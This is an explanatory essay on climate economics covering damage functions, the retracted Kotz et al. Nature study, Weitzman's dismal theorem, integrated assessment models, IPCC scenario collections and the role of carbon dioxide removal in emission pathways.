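Many readers find the result for 6°C hard to believe. By WBGU's figures, the last ice age was only about 4°C colder than the pre-industrial climate, and ice sheets then covered most of Canada and Scandinavia. In DICE-2023, 6°C of warming, a larger change in the other direction, would cost the world less than seven years of growth at 2 percent a year. The model's estimated loss reaches half of world output only at 12°C. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that warming of 11 or 12°C would expose the places where most people now live to spells of heat and humidity that the human body cannot survive.

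The evidence does not dictate a quadratic curve. In 2012 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proposed

loss = 1 − 1 ÷ [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754]

which gives 3 percent at 3°C, much like DICE-2023, but 50 percent at 6°C and 99 percent at 12°C. Weitzman chose the 50 percent himself, so his curve has no better support at high temperatures than Nordhaus's. Nordhaus and Moffat looked for a sharp upturn in the published estimates and found none, but few studies go beyond 4°C. Barrage and Nordhaus warn against relying on their own function above that level. The warning matters little for their optimal path, which stays below 3°C this century, and a great deal for anyone using the model to think about disasters.

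Surveys also disagree about moderate warming. Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner found in 2017 that 3°C of warming would cost about 7 to 8 percent of output, or 9 to 10 percent with catastrophic risks included. They argued that earlier surveys had flattened the damage curve by treating repeated estimates from the same few authors as independent evidence. Nordhaus presented both his own function and theirs in his Nobel prize paper, as *Between Two Worlds* (2022) recounts. The EPA used theirs, the higher of the two, in its 2023 estimates of the social cost of carbon. Howard (2026) told a workshop in Gothenburg that disparities remained even after recent updates. Despite their reputation for objectivity, such surveys require judgments about which studies to count and how far those studies depend on each other.

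### Learning from past temperatures

In *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) estimated the damage statistically, using data on 166 countries from 1960 to 2010. They compared each country with itself in warmer and cooler years, so that lasting differences between countries such as Norway and Nigeria would not distort the result. They reported that productivity peaks at an average temperature of 13°C, so a warm year tends to help a cold country and hurt a hot one. Combined with climate projections, their estimates imply that unchecked warming would leave global income in 2100 more than 20 percent lower than it would otherwise be.

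Much of that loss depends on whether heat lowers the level of output or its growth. Suppose that an economy growing at 2 percent a year grows by only 1 percent in an unusually hot year. If heat affects the level, output is 1 percent lower for as long as the heat lasts, and a permanently hotter climate costs 1 percent. If heat affects growth, the economy falls another 1 percent behind every year. After 75 years,

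1.01^75 ÷ 1.02^75 ≈ 0.48,

so the loss is 52 percent. The first hot year looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, economists have to see whether output recovers when the temperature goes back down, and the data are noisy.

Burke and colleagues allowed temperature to affect economic growth. Tol thinks models in which growth depends on the temperature itself are inconsistent with the rest of the climate literature, and he prefers those in which growth responds to a change in temperature. Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton tested hundreds of specifications in 2021. Their best-performing growth models were consistent with anything from a loss of 84 percent to a gain of 359 percent by 2100, while the level models clustered around losses of 1 to 3 percent. The narrower range looks more trustworthy, although precision alone doesn't prove that the level models are right. In 2024,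 Ishan Nath and colleagues found an intermediate pattern in which effects persist for years but don't accumulate forever, with a loss of 2 to 3 percent for each degree of permanent warming.

#### Local or global temperature

Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, switched the measure of temperature to the global mean. Earlier studies mostly compared countries in the same year, which removes anything that affects all of them at once, including the effects of a globally warm year. Bilal and Känzig used one dataset of 173 countries from 1960 and another of 43 countries from 1860, both ending in 2019. They removed the long-run trend and tracked world output after unexpectedly warm spells.

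In the 2026 version, a temporary 1°C shock to global temperature lowers output per person by 14 percent after six years in the larger dataset, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 22 percent. A permanent rise of 1°C lowers it by 22 percent in that dataset and by 34 percent in the longer one. The same method gives only about 3 percent when it uses each country's own temperature. The paper attributes the difference to droughts, storms and heavy rain, which depend on the state of the oceans and the whole atmosphere and account for about half of the effect. It calculates that if warming reaches 3°C in 2100, output will be 53 percent lower than without further warming, and it puts the social cost of carbon at more than 1,200 dollars.

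There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of these estimates. No 1°C shock has ever occurred, so Bilal and Känzig scale up the effects of natural swings in global temperature, which are closer to a tenth or two of a degree. There is also only one global temperature series, so adding countries does not add independent warm spells. Three of the strongest El Niños since 1960 fell close to the 1973 oil crisis, the debt crisis of the early 1980s and the Asian financial crisis. Bilal and Känzig control for economic conditions and get similar results without El Niño, which helps, but the record is still short. Their estimates also imply that world income would now be over 20 percent higher without the warming since 1960. They argue that nobody noticed this loss because it built up in small steps.

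An earlier version of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* estimated a loss of 12 percent per degree of warming. The later headline figure of over 20 percent seems to differ mainly because it refers to permanent warming, since the earlier version's social cost of carbon was, if anything, slightly higher. EDHEC Climate Institute, a French research centre on climate and finance, considers the method useful for testing whether local studies miss shocks common to all countries. However, the method loses the regional detail that banks and governments want.

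Other researchers have found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Neal, Newell and Pitman (2025) added global weather to a conventional model based on local weather. The projected loss by 2100 under high emissions rose from about 11 to 40 percent, and the optimal warming fell from 2.7 to 1.7°C, according to a summary of *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming*. The yearly review *10 New Insights in Climate Science 2026/2027* concludes that the social cost of carbon may be up to four times higher than earlier estimates. That increase comes from using better climate models, and Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* lists the 40 percent loss as a separate finding.

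Studies of local and global temperature both use the effects of short fluctuations in a cooler world to predict the effects of lasting warming. This may overstate the damage, because farmers who cannot change crops for one hot summer can do so over thirty years. It may also understate the damage, because a reservoir that can supply a city through one dry year cannot do so through thirty.

### The study that Nature retracted

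The most widely publicised recent estimate has been withdrawn by its authors. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They used data on regions within countries, included daily swings in temperature and extreme rainfall, and estimated how long the effects on growth lasted. They concluded that world income in 2049 would be 19 percent lower than without climate change, almost regardless of future emissions. PIK converted this to damage of 38 trillion dollars a year by mid-century, with a likely range of 19 to 59 trillion.

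The *Nature* study projected a loss of 62 percent by 2100, about three times as much as similar work. In one of two critiques published in August 2025, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang traced much of this result to Uzbekistan. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the country's figures for 1995 to 1999 were based on market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for local prices, which created a large false jump in the data between 1999 and 2000. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that the estimate came close to those in earlier literature when the critics left Uzbekistan out.

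The second critic, Christof Schötz, objected to the treatment of uncertainty. Neighbouring regions share weather and economic shocks, so a thousand regions provide much less evidence than a thousand independent cases. He argued that the results were not statistically significant after a proper correction.

The authors corrected the Uzbek data, changed how they controlled for economic trends and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The central estimate for mid-century fell from 19 to 17 percent, while the likely range widened from 11–29 to 6–31 percent. *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 (PIK, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). They plan to submit a new version. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores correlations between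 distant regions in the same economic zone.

The small change in the central estimate is only partly reassuring, because the method and the data changed together. In the original method, five bad years of data from one country could shift a global projection by a factor of about three. The retraction doesn't show that damage is small, but the 17 percent estimate has not yet passed peer review.

By then, the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, had already built the study's damage function into the scenarios that banks use to examine climate risk. This raised the estimated loss at 3°C late in the century from 7–14 percent to around 30 percent, according to *Recalibrating climate risk*. On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to take it into account and promised an updated method for the scenarios due at the end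 of 2026.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009, Weitzman argued that when there is a small chance of ruin, the expected loss may not be finite, so a cost-benefit calculation cannot give an answer. He called this the dismal theorem.

The argument begins by asking how much consumption society should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the far future. In models like DICE, an extra unit is worth C^(−η) to people whose consumption is C times today's level. With η = 2, it is worth 100 times as much if consumption has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. The answer depends on the expected value:

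E[C^(−η)] = sum of (probability of each C) × C^(−η)

Next comes the question of how quickly the probabilities shrink. Suppose the chance of a fall to a tenth is 1 in 100, to a hundredth 1 in 1,000, and to a thousandth 1 in 10,000. The terms of the sum are then

0.01 × 100 = 1

0.001 × 10,000 = 10

0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100

and so on. Each outcome is ten times less likely than the one before but adds ten times as much, so the sum grows without limit. With a bell curve for the growth rate of consumption, the probabilities shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite.

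Weitzman's main step was to show why it is unsafe to assume a bell curve. Even if growth follows one, economists do not know its width and must estimate it from a limited number of observations. Allowing for that uncertainty produces a distribution with a "fat tail", in which extreme outcomes are rare but still likely enough to make the expected value infinite. It remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

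Taken literally, Weitzman's result implies that society should sacrifice almost everything now for a slightly safer future. He did not recommend that. He set a lower bound on consumption, tied to what people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. This makes the implied sacrifice finite, but its size depends heavily on the bound and on the shape of the tail, and there is little evidence about either. He roughly estimated a 5 percent chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, once slow feedbacks were included. Those figures now look high. In 2021 the IPCC judged a climate sensitivity above 5°C unlikely, although its estimate leaves out some of the slow feedbacks.

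Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the distribution has a fat tail and the value of additional consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that value has a ceiling, the expected loss is finite. He also pointed out that the same reasoning would require unlimited spending against every remote threat to humanity, such as a large asteroid, and no society behaves like that. People can also learn about the danger over time. When he ran DICE with a very high climate sensitivity and steep damage, the economy collapsed only if governments also failed to act as the danger became clear.

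Nordhaus is right that the theorem can't justify unlimited spending. His point about learning is weaker, because CO2 stays in the air for centuries and society can't refreeze an ice sheet after discovering the danger. Weitzman is also right on the practical point that a model that examines only central estimates leaves out much of the reason for concern. In 2021, Simon Dietz and colleagues tried to quantify what such models omit, which Canary Media's *Economists must grapple with climate tipping points before it's too late* calls the first formal attempt. They found that tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by about 25 percent, with roughly a one-in-ten chance that they more than double it. The extra 1 percent in DICE-2023 comes from this study.

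### Deaths, species and cultures

Economists usually price deaths by how much people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay 100 dollars to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death. These values strongly affect the totals. In the GIVE model's estimate of 185 dollars per tonne, deaths from heat and cold account for about 90 dollars and farming for most of the rest.

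This method puts a lower price on poorer people's lives because they can pay less. In 1995 an IPCC chapter valued a death in a poor country at about a tenth of one in a rich country, and several governments protested. Using one value for everyone avoids this objection, but that value no longer measures what people would actually pay.

To value species, economists rely largely on surveys, which can give odd results. In an American experiment from the early 1990s, people said they would pay an average of about 80 dollars to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, 78 dollars to save 20,000 and 88 dollars to save 200,000. They seem to have been expressing support for a cause more than valuing a number of birds.

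Treating such losses as lost output also assumes that more goods can make up for less nature. In 2008 Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson dropped that assumption in a version of DICE. As goods become plentiful and nature scarcer, what remains of nature becomes more valuable. In their model, this effect alone justified much stronger emission cuts, even with Nordhaus's discount rate. Barrage and Nordhaus say that consumption in DICE should include health, the environment and perhaps the welfare of other species, but the studies behind most of their damage estimate generally omit biodiversity.

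A 2024 review by Frances Moore and colleagues, *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, combined 1,823 published estimates from 147 studies with a survey of their authors. The published values vary widely, with a long tail of high estimates. UC Davis' *The High Cost of Carbon* explains that current estimates poorly represent several important effects on human welfare. Adjusting for these effects gave an average of just over 280 dollars per tonne, well above the GIVE estimate.

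The loss of a culture hardly counts in any of these totals. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state of about 10,000 people, produces less than a millionth of world output. If the sea made it uninhabitable, a damage function that scales with output would show almost no damage. Economists could add the cost of resettling the islanders, but that would leave out the loss of the country itself, and it is hard to say who could put a price on that.

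### Whose dollar counts

The total also depends on how much a dollar lost by a poor person counts. DICE treats the world as one economy, so a dollar lost today counts the same whoever loses it. But the model already assumes that an extra dollar matters less to richer generations, with η = 1.5. Applying the same rule to people alive today gives each loss a weight of

(average income ÷ own income)^1.5

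A person with a quarter of the average income gets a weight of 8, and one with four times the average gets 1/8. Suppose warming costs a rich region, where incomes are four times the average, 100 billion dollars, and a poor region, where incomes are a quarter of the average, 50 billion. The unweighted total is 150 billion. The weighted total is 100 ÷ 8 + 50 × 8 = 412.5 billion, of which 400 billion comes from the poor region.

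The choice of reference income changes the figure again. If officials in the rich region set the weight of their own citizens at 1, the weight for the poor region becomes 64, and the total rises to 3,300 billion dollars. The ranking of policies stays the same if officials weight the costs in the same way. But if they compare the 3,300 billion with unweighted dollars spent at home, they treat every dollar of spending as if it came from the rich.

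Supporters consider income weights consistent, since few people would defend caring about inequality between generations but not within one. Critics reply that governments don't weight other policies this way, and that direct aid might help poor countries more than expensive emission cuts would. The argument for aid has the same weakness as Nordhaus's argument about investing for descendants, because it works only if someone sends the aid. Germany's environment agency uses income weights in its estimates of climate damage. In 2023 the White House issued guidance allowing American agencies to use them, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025.

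## How process-based models turn a carbon budget into emission pathways

Process-based models mostly start from a carbon budget and leave out the damage function. Their output is an emission pathway, which gives emissions in steps of five or ten years, usually to 2100, and the power stations, vehicles, farms and forests that would produce them.

### What goes in

The models' main inputs are population, income, energy demand, technology costs, land and assumed climate policies. *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals* (Riahi, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2022) assessed the published pathways for the IPCC. In these pathways, world population reaches 8.5 to 9.7 billion by 2050, and the economy grows by 2.7 to 4.1 percent a year from 2015, reaching 2.5 to 4 times its 2015 size by 2050. Even without new climate policies, final energy demand grows by only 23 to 92 percent over the same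 period, so modellers assume that each unit of energy will support much more income.

For each technology, the modelling team enters a cost, an efficiency, a lifetime and a maximum rate of expansion. For land, the team enters crop yields, diets and the amount of carbon that forests store. It must also decide which countries act and when.

### Solving the whole century or one period at a time

MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM, from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, joins an energy model to a model of farming and forestry. The energy part minimises the total cost of supplying energy over the century:

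minimise Σ cost_t ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here cost_t is the cost in year t, and r is the discount rate. The computer varies how much of each technology the world builds and runs in every region and period. Supply has to cover demand, no technology can expand faster than the rate set for it, and total net CO2 emissions can't exceed the budget.

Because the model solves all periods together, investment in 2030 reflects conditions in 2060. If the carbon budget would force a new coal plant to close after ten years, the solution includes the plant only if it pays for itself by then. REMIND, from PIK in Potsdam, also solves all periods together. It maximises welfare, as DICE does, but represents the energy system in detail instead of using a single cost curve.

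GCAM, from an American national laboratory and the University of Maryland, works through the century one period at a time. In each period it adjusts the prices of fuels, electricity, crops and other goods until supply equals demand in every market, then carries the surviving equipment into the next period. *Model comparison based on scope and methods*, a catalogue from the modellers' association IAMC, classes this approach as "myopic" because investors in the model respond to current conditions without knowing what comes later.

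GCAM also divides each market among rival technologies. Suppose that a technology's share is proportional to its cost raised to the power of −3. One that costs 20 percent more than its only rival then gets

1.2^(−3) ÷ (1 + 1.2^(−3)) ≈ 37 percent

of the market. In a pure cost minimisation it would get nothing until the cheaper technology reached a limit. GCAM's result looks more like a real market, while MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM is closer to what a planner with perfect knowledge would do.

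### How the budget produces a carbon price

Suppose the world has to cut 10 Gt of CO2 in some year. Replacing coal plants with wind power can cut 6 Gt at 30 dollars a tonne, and the remaining 4 Gt costs 100 dollars a tonne. If the budget were one tonne smaller, the extra cut would also cost 100 dollars. Economists call this figure the shadow price of the budget. It is well above the average cost of the cuts, 58 dollars a tonne.

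A uniform carbon tax of 100 dollars would lead companies to make the same cuts. Governments could also use regulations or subsidies, so no one has to be charged the shadow price. It measures how tight the limit is, unlike the social cost of carbon, which measures damage.

In a model that looks ahead, the discount rate determines how fast this price rises. Suppose that cutting one more tonne costs 100 dollars in 2030 and 300 dollars in 2050, and that the discount rate is 5 percent. Seen from 2030, the later cut costs 300 ÷ 1.05^20 ≈ 113 dollars. Making it in 2030 instead saves 13 dollars and leaves total emissions unchanged. Such swaps stop saving money only when the price rises at exactly the discount rate:

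price in year t = starting price × (1 + r)^t

In the pathways that Riahi and colleagues assessed, the central carbon price for limiting warming to 2°C rises from about 90 dollars in 2030 to 210 dollars in 2050, or 4.3 percent a year. For 1.5°C, it rises from 220 to 630 dollars, or 5.4 percent a year. These rates are close to the discount rate of about 5 percent that many teams use, so the steep rise in carbon prices is partly a result of that assumption.

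GCAM can't spread a budget over the century in this way, because its results for each period don't depend on later periods. Its users can set a path for the carbon price, run the model and add up the emissions. If the total is over the budget, they raise the price and run it again.

A high carbon price can reduce income by only a few percent. Riahi and colleagues report that world output in 2050 is 1.3 to 2.7 percent lower in the 2°C pathways than it would be without the policies, and 2.6 to 4.2 percent lower in the 1.5°C pathways. With growth of 3 percent a year, the world would reach the same income at most about a year and a half later. These figures exclude the benefits of avoided warming.

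The cuts also vary by sector, because some emissions are much cheaper to eliminate than others. In the 2°C pathways, CO2 emissions from energy supply fall by around 97 percent between 2019 and 2050, while those from buildings, transport and industry fall by only about half.

### A toy pathway

The link between budget and timing needs only a triangle. Suppose that the world emits 40 Gt of CO2 a year, has a budget of 400 Gt and cuts emissions in a straight line to zero over T years. The total is half the starting rate times T:

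½ × 40 × T = 400, so T = 20 years.

Now suppose that people will later remove 200 Gt from the air. Emissions before then can total 600 Gt, so

½ × 40 × T = 600, and T = 30 years.

Planning to remove CO2 later reduces the required annual cut in emissions from 2 Gt to about 1.3 Gt. After 30 years, however, the world is 200 Gt over its budget, which adds 0.09°C of warming by the IPCC's central estimate of TCRE. Removing the excess at 5 Gt a year would take another 40 years.

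Discounting makes the longer path attractive to a cost-minimising model. If removal costs 300 dollars a tonne in 50 years, its present cost is about 26 dollars at a discount rate of 5 percent and 111 dollars at 2 percent. At the higher rate, removal in 50 years costs less than any cut today that costs more than 26 dollars. Riahi and colleagues accordingly found that lower discount rates favour earlier cuts, with less removal and less overshoot. (Whether anyone could remove so much CO2 is another matter.)

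### The chance of staying below the limit

A carbon budget only approximates a pathway's effect on temperature, because methane, aerosols and other pollutants change along with the energy system. Modellers therefore feed all the emissions into a simple climate model, such as MAGICC or FaIR, which runs in a fraction of a second. They run it hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different plausible settings for factors such as climate sensitivity and the carbon cycle. If warming stays below 2°C in 670 of 1,000 runs, the pathway has a 67 percent chance of meeting that limit. If the chance is too low, the modellers tighten the budget and start again.

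The IPCC sorts pathways by these probabilities. The category for 1.5°C "with no or limited overshoot" requires a better than even chance of being below 1.5°C in 2100, but allows up to a 67 percent chance of exceeding it earlier. The percentages cover only uncertainty about the climate. They assume that the world follows the pathway, and nobody has calculated how likely that is.

### The shared socioeconomic pathways

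If one team assumes 7 billion people in 2100 and another assumes 12 billion, their results will differ for reasons unrelated to climate policy. In the 2010s, researchers agreed on five standard sets of assumptions, the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs). Each combines a short description of how societies develop with figures for population, income, education and urban growth. The population figures below come from the original version, which researchers have since updated.

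| Pathway | Story | World population in 2100 | Cutting emissions | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Sustainable development | About 7 billion | Easier | Easier |
| SSP2 | Middle of the road | About 9 billion | Moderate | Moderate |
| SSP3 | Rivalry between regions | Over 12 billion | Hard | Hard |
| SSP4 | Deep inequality | About 9 billion | Easier | Hard |
| SSP5 | Rapid growth on fossil fuels | About 7 billion | Hard | Easier |

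The stories contain no new climate policy. Modellers add a limit afterwards and compare the results with and without it to find its cost. In the label SSP1-2.6, 2.6 is the extra heating of the Earth in 2100, in watts per square metre. In the original exercise, no model produced a pathway that reached 2.6 watts in the SSP3 world. Modellers call such a combination "infeasible", meaning that the computer found no solution within the rules they had set, which is a weaker claim than physical impossibility.

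### How the models gained their place in the IPCC

The IPCC organised its own scenarios until 2006, when it handed the work to researchers. It had relied on two models for its first two sets, in the early 1990s, and six for the set it published in 2000. *Organising Policy-Relevant Knowledge for Climate Action* (Cointe, Cassen and Nadaï, 2019) traces what followed through documents and interviews. One interviewee recalled that the IPCC's chairman had doubted whether the modelling teams had the funding and support to take over, so a few of them agreed overnight to found an organisation. This became the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), which dates from 2007.

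The models shared little theory. A modeller who worked on IMAGE, a Dutch model, told Cointe and colleagues that he preferred to describe farming in cows and tonnes of cereal, not euros. REMIND, by contrast, grew out of economics. Comparison projects gave the teams a way to work together. Organisers drew up a grid with climate policies (typically a 2°C limit) along one side and the factor they wanted to test, such as the available technologies, along the other. Every team ran the same 10 to 20 cases. The organisers also gave all the models the same carbon price and compared how far emissions fell.

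Such projects produced 95 percent of the 1,184 scenarios in the IPCC's 2014 report, and just two of them supplied more than 60 percent. The European Union, which already had a 2°C target, paid for several of them. The teams submitted their results to a common database hosted by IIASA, in a standard format that IPCC authors could easily use. The database grew to 3,131 scenarios for the 2022 report (IIASA 2022).

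In *Anticipating futures through models* (2020), van Beek, Hajer and colleagues trace the models' role in policy back to 1970. They attribute the models' success to their breadth and to a community that kept adapting its scenarios to what policymakers wanted. Two of the five, Detlef van Vuuren and Christophe Cassen, have worked in modelling teams, so this is partly an inside account. But Cointe and colleagues, who also include Cassen, are fairly blunt about the drawbacks. Many modellers also wrote the IPCC chapters that assessed their results, and some interviewees worried about "group thinking" as teams kept answering the same questions. The overlap is hard to avoid when so few people understand the models, but it leaves less room for outside criticism.

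### Results that people read as forecasts or plans

A pathway shows a low-cost way to meet the limit if population, income and costs develop as assumed and governments act together from a given date. Changing these conditions changes the pathway. When modellers assumed that countries would follow their 2021 pledges until 2030 before aiming for 2°C, emissions had to fall about 70 percent faster after 2030 than with immediate action. The model doesn't predict whether governments will act immediately or follow their pledges until 2030.

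Other people who use the results tend to leave out the conditions. Many studies of climate damage called a very high emission scenario, RCP8.5, "business as usual", although its designers had meant it as the upper end of the range. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this label in 2020 because the scenario assumed a huge expansion of coal.

Pathways can also inform government plans. At the 2023 climate conference in Dubai, governments recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires emissions to fall by 43 percent between 2019 and 2030. That figure is the median of the IPCC's 1.5°C pathways, most of which show cuts of between 34 and 60 percent. It is a useful rough guide, but its precision is misleading, because a median has a clear meaning only if it comes from a drawn sample, and the database contains whatever pathways teams chose to submit. If five teams each submit one pathway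 with a 40 percent cut, and a sixth submits fifteen variants with a 50 percent cut, the median is 50 percent, even though five of the six models gave 40 percent.

Modellers complained to Cointe and colleagues that outsiders treat the databases as "statistical samples" without reading the study protocols. Outsiders were not entirely to blame, because much of what users need to know passed between the teams in conversation. Partly to fix this, Guivarch, Kriegler and colleagues (2022) set out the models and their assumptions in *Scenarios and modelling methods*, an annex to the IPCC report.

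### The scenarios for the next IPCC report

Climate modellers can run only a few scenarios, because a full simulation of the Earth takes so much computing time. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, chose seven for the research that will feed into the next IPCC report.

| Scenario | What happens | Intended result |
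|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | Emissions as high as plausible |
| High-to-Low | The same until after mid-century, then deep cuts | Net zero CO2 by 2100 |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | No climate goal |
| Medium-to-Low | Stronger action begins only around 2040 | Net zero CO2 by 2100 |
| Low | Countries roughly meet their 2030 pledges, then go further | Probably below 2°C throughout |
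| Very Low | Cuts as fast as plausible | 1.5°C in 2100 after a small overshoot |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts, then very large removals | 1.5°C in 2100 after a larger overshoot |

Preliminary estimates of warming in 2100 range from about 1.5 to almost 3.5°C, a narrower range than before at both ends. Van Vuuren and colleagues judge that cheap renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends have made the old high extreme, SSP5-8.5, implausible. At the low end, the world has already missed the early cuts that many older scenarios assumed. According to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, even the lowest scenario now passes 1.5°C, while warming in the highest could still exceed 4°C if climate sensitivity is high.

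Van Vuuren and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that readers should not take even the Medium one as the most likely. They acknowledge that plausibility is a subjective judgment. Dropping the implausible extremes makes the set more useful for planning, but it may also encourage the old mistake of reading scenarios as forecasts, because a range of plausible outcomes looks a lot like one.

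The new scenarios also differ from the textbook case of one world carbon price. In the three lowest scenarios, prices start higher in rich countries than in poor ones and converge by 2050 in the Very Low scenario and by 2070 in the other two. The modellers made this change mainly because a single world price in 2030 was no longer believable.

All seven scenarios leave out the effects of climate change on society, because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate those effects and would count them twice if the models had already included them. As a result, the economy in the High scenario keeps growing through roughly 3°C of warming with no damage from it, such as lost harvests.

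## What the scenario collections assume about carbon removal, technology and fairness

The largest collection of emission pathways belongs to the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (AR6), whose volume on cutting emissions came out in April 2022. Modelling teams submitted 3,131 scenarios during a 22-month window that opened in September 2019, according to IIASA's *AR6 Scenario Explorer and Scenarios Database* (2022). Of these, 2,266 had global data, as Kikstra (2022) reports in a supplement. The IPCC rejected about a quarter of the global scenarios, mainly because emissions or energy use in the starting years looked unrealistic. Kikstra, Nicholls and colleagues (2022) report in *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways* that 1,686 scenarios passed the check, and that 1,202 of them covered enough gases up to 2100 to calculate temperatures. Only 97 of those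 limited warming to 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot.

With the simple climate model MAGICC, 97 of the 1,202 scenarios, or 8 percent, meet the limit. With a second model, FaIR, 203 of the same scenarios do, or 17 percent. Neither share is the world's chance of meeting the limit, because both also depend on what teams choose to study. About one scenario in thirty fell into the lowest category of warming in the IPCC's 2007 report, compared with about one in eight in 2014, because demand for studies of low warming had grown. Emissions rose over those seven years, so the larger share does not mean that low warming had become more likely.

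A few models also supply most of the scenarios. Six model families produced about 95 percent of the 574 AR6 scenarios that Scheifinger, Brutschin and colleagues examined in *Exploring patterns of distributional justice in global climate change mitigation scenarios*, all of which keep warming below 2.5°C. If all six omit the same important factor, adding more scenarios from them won't reveal the omission. The same caution will apply to the next IPCC report because it will draw on another open call, IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative*.

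### Removal in the models and in the world

Carbon dioxide removal ranges from planting forests to filtering CO2 out of the air with machines. Apart from forests, modellers have relied most on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). People grow plants, which absorb CO2, then burn or ferment them for energy, capture the CO2 and store it underground. *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* (Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues, 2026) finds BECCS in 516 of 540 AR6 scenarios compatible with the Paris Agreement.

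Discounting explains much of the appeal of carbon removal. At a rate of 5 percent a year, removal that costs 200 dollars a tonne in 55 years counts as only about 14 dollars a tonne today. Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) looks cheaper still because it also produces energy to sell.

The amounts are large. Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025), in *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures*, added up the CO2 that land and carbon capture store before the world reaches net zero in the AR6 scenarios for 1.5°C. The totals ranged from 157 to 534 Gt across twelve model versions, and the highest exceeds the 500 Gt budget that the IPCC gave for an even chance of 1.5°C. (These totals may include CO2 captured at coal and gas plants, which prevents new emissions but takes nothing out of the air.)

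*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) puts actual removal at about 2.2 Gt a year. Nearly all of it comes from new and regrowing forests. Newer methods, including BECCS, removed about 0.002 Gt in 2025. In *Current levels of CDR*, Smith, Grassi and colleagues (2026) found only three BECCS plants operating that year, all in the United States, with a combined total of about half a million tonnes. The largest had stopped injecting CO2 for eleven months after its operators detected fluid moving in the underground reservoir.

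For the 2026 edition of the same assessment, eight modelling teams ran three new scenarios. Gidden and colleagues give these median results for removal, in Gt of CO2 a year:

| Scenario | All removal, 2035 | All removal, 2050 | Newer methods, 2050 | All removal, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries meet current targets and pledges | 3.1 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 12.0 |
| Highest possible ambition from now | 3.9 | 8.8 | 3.5 | 15.3 |
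| Highest ambition after ten years' delay | 3.1 | 7.0 | 2.2 | 23.6 |

To reach 3.5 Gt by 2050, the newer methods would have to grow by about 35 percent a year for 25 years. They grew by 36 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, so the long-run rate is conceivable, but very few industries have sustained such growth for so long. The next few years look harder because the highest-ambition scenarios include 0.07 Gt from newer methods in 2030, which would require removal to double every year from 2025. Plants now operating or under construction would provide about 0.008 Gt, and in recent years only a fifth of planned capacity has led to removal.

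#### The moral hazard charge

In *Science*, Anderson and Peters (2016) accused governments and modellers of creating a moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the losses, by relying on future carbon removal. In many of the 76 scenarios they examined with a likely chance of staying below 2°C, future removal was about as large as the whole remaining carbon budget. Growing the biomass would typically take one to two times the land area of India. If governments cut emissions less because they expected removal to work, and it then failed, vulnerable people with low emissions would suffer most. Anderson and Peters called this an "unjust and high-stakes gamble". They supported research into removal, but thought governments should plan as if it would not work at scale.

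Klaus Lackner, who develops machines for capturing CO2 from the air, and his co-authors replied that nobody had shown that faith in removal delayed anything. They argued that countries fail to cut emissions because each hopes the others will do it, and that giving up on removal would not change that. Anderson and Peters answered that fossil fuel use is considerably lower in 2°C scenarios without BECCS than in those with it. Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016) reprints the exchange.

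That answer is correct about the models but doesn't settle what governments did. It shows that assuming removal reduces the emissions cuts a scenario needs, but Lackner's group had asked for evidence that ministers cut emissions less because they expected removal. Anderson and Peters themselves complained that removal was almost completely absent from policy discussions, which makes it hard to argue that politicians were consciously counting on it. They may still have relied on it without knowing, because modellers usually reported net emissions, and a minister could read a 2°C pathway without seeing how much removal it contained.

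The modellers reply that scenarios are tools for exploring options, not predictions. The IPCC also picked out five illustrative pathways from the AR6 collection, including one that relies heavily on renewable energy and another that emphasises lower energy demand. In the new highest-ambition scenarios, emissions cuts provide 84 percent of what is needed to reach net zero CO2, and removal provides 16 percent. Gidden and colleagues also find that a ten-year delay raises peak warming by about 0.15°C and requires 28 percent more removal between net zero and 2100. In the previous edition, *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* (Gidden, Roe and colleagues, 2024) found that scenarios closer to sustainable development used less removal.

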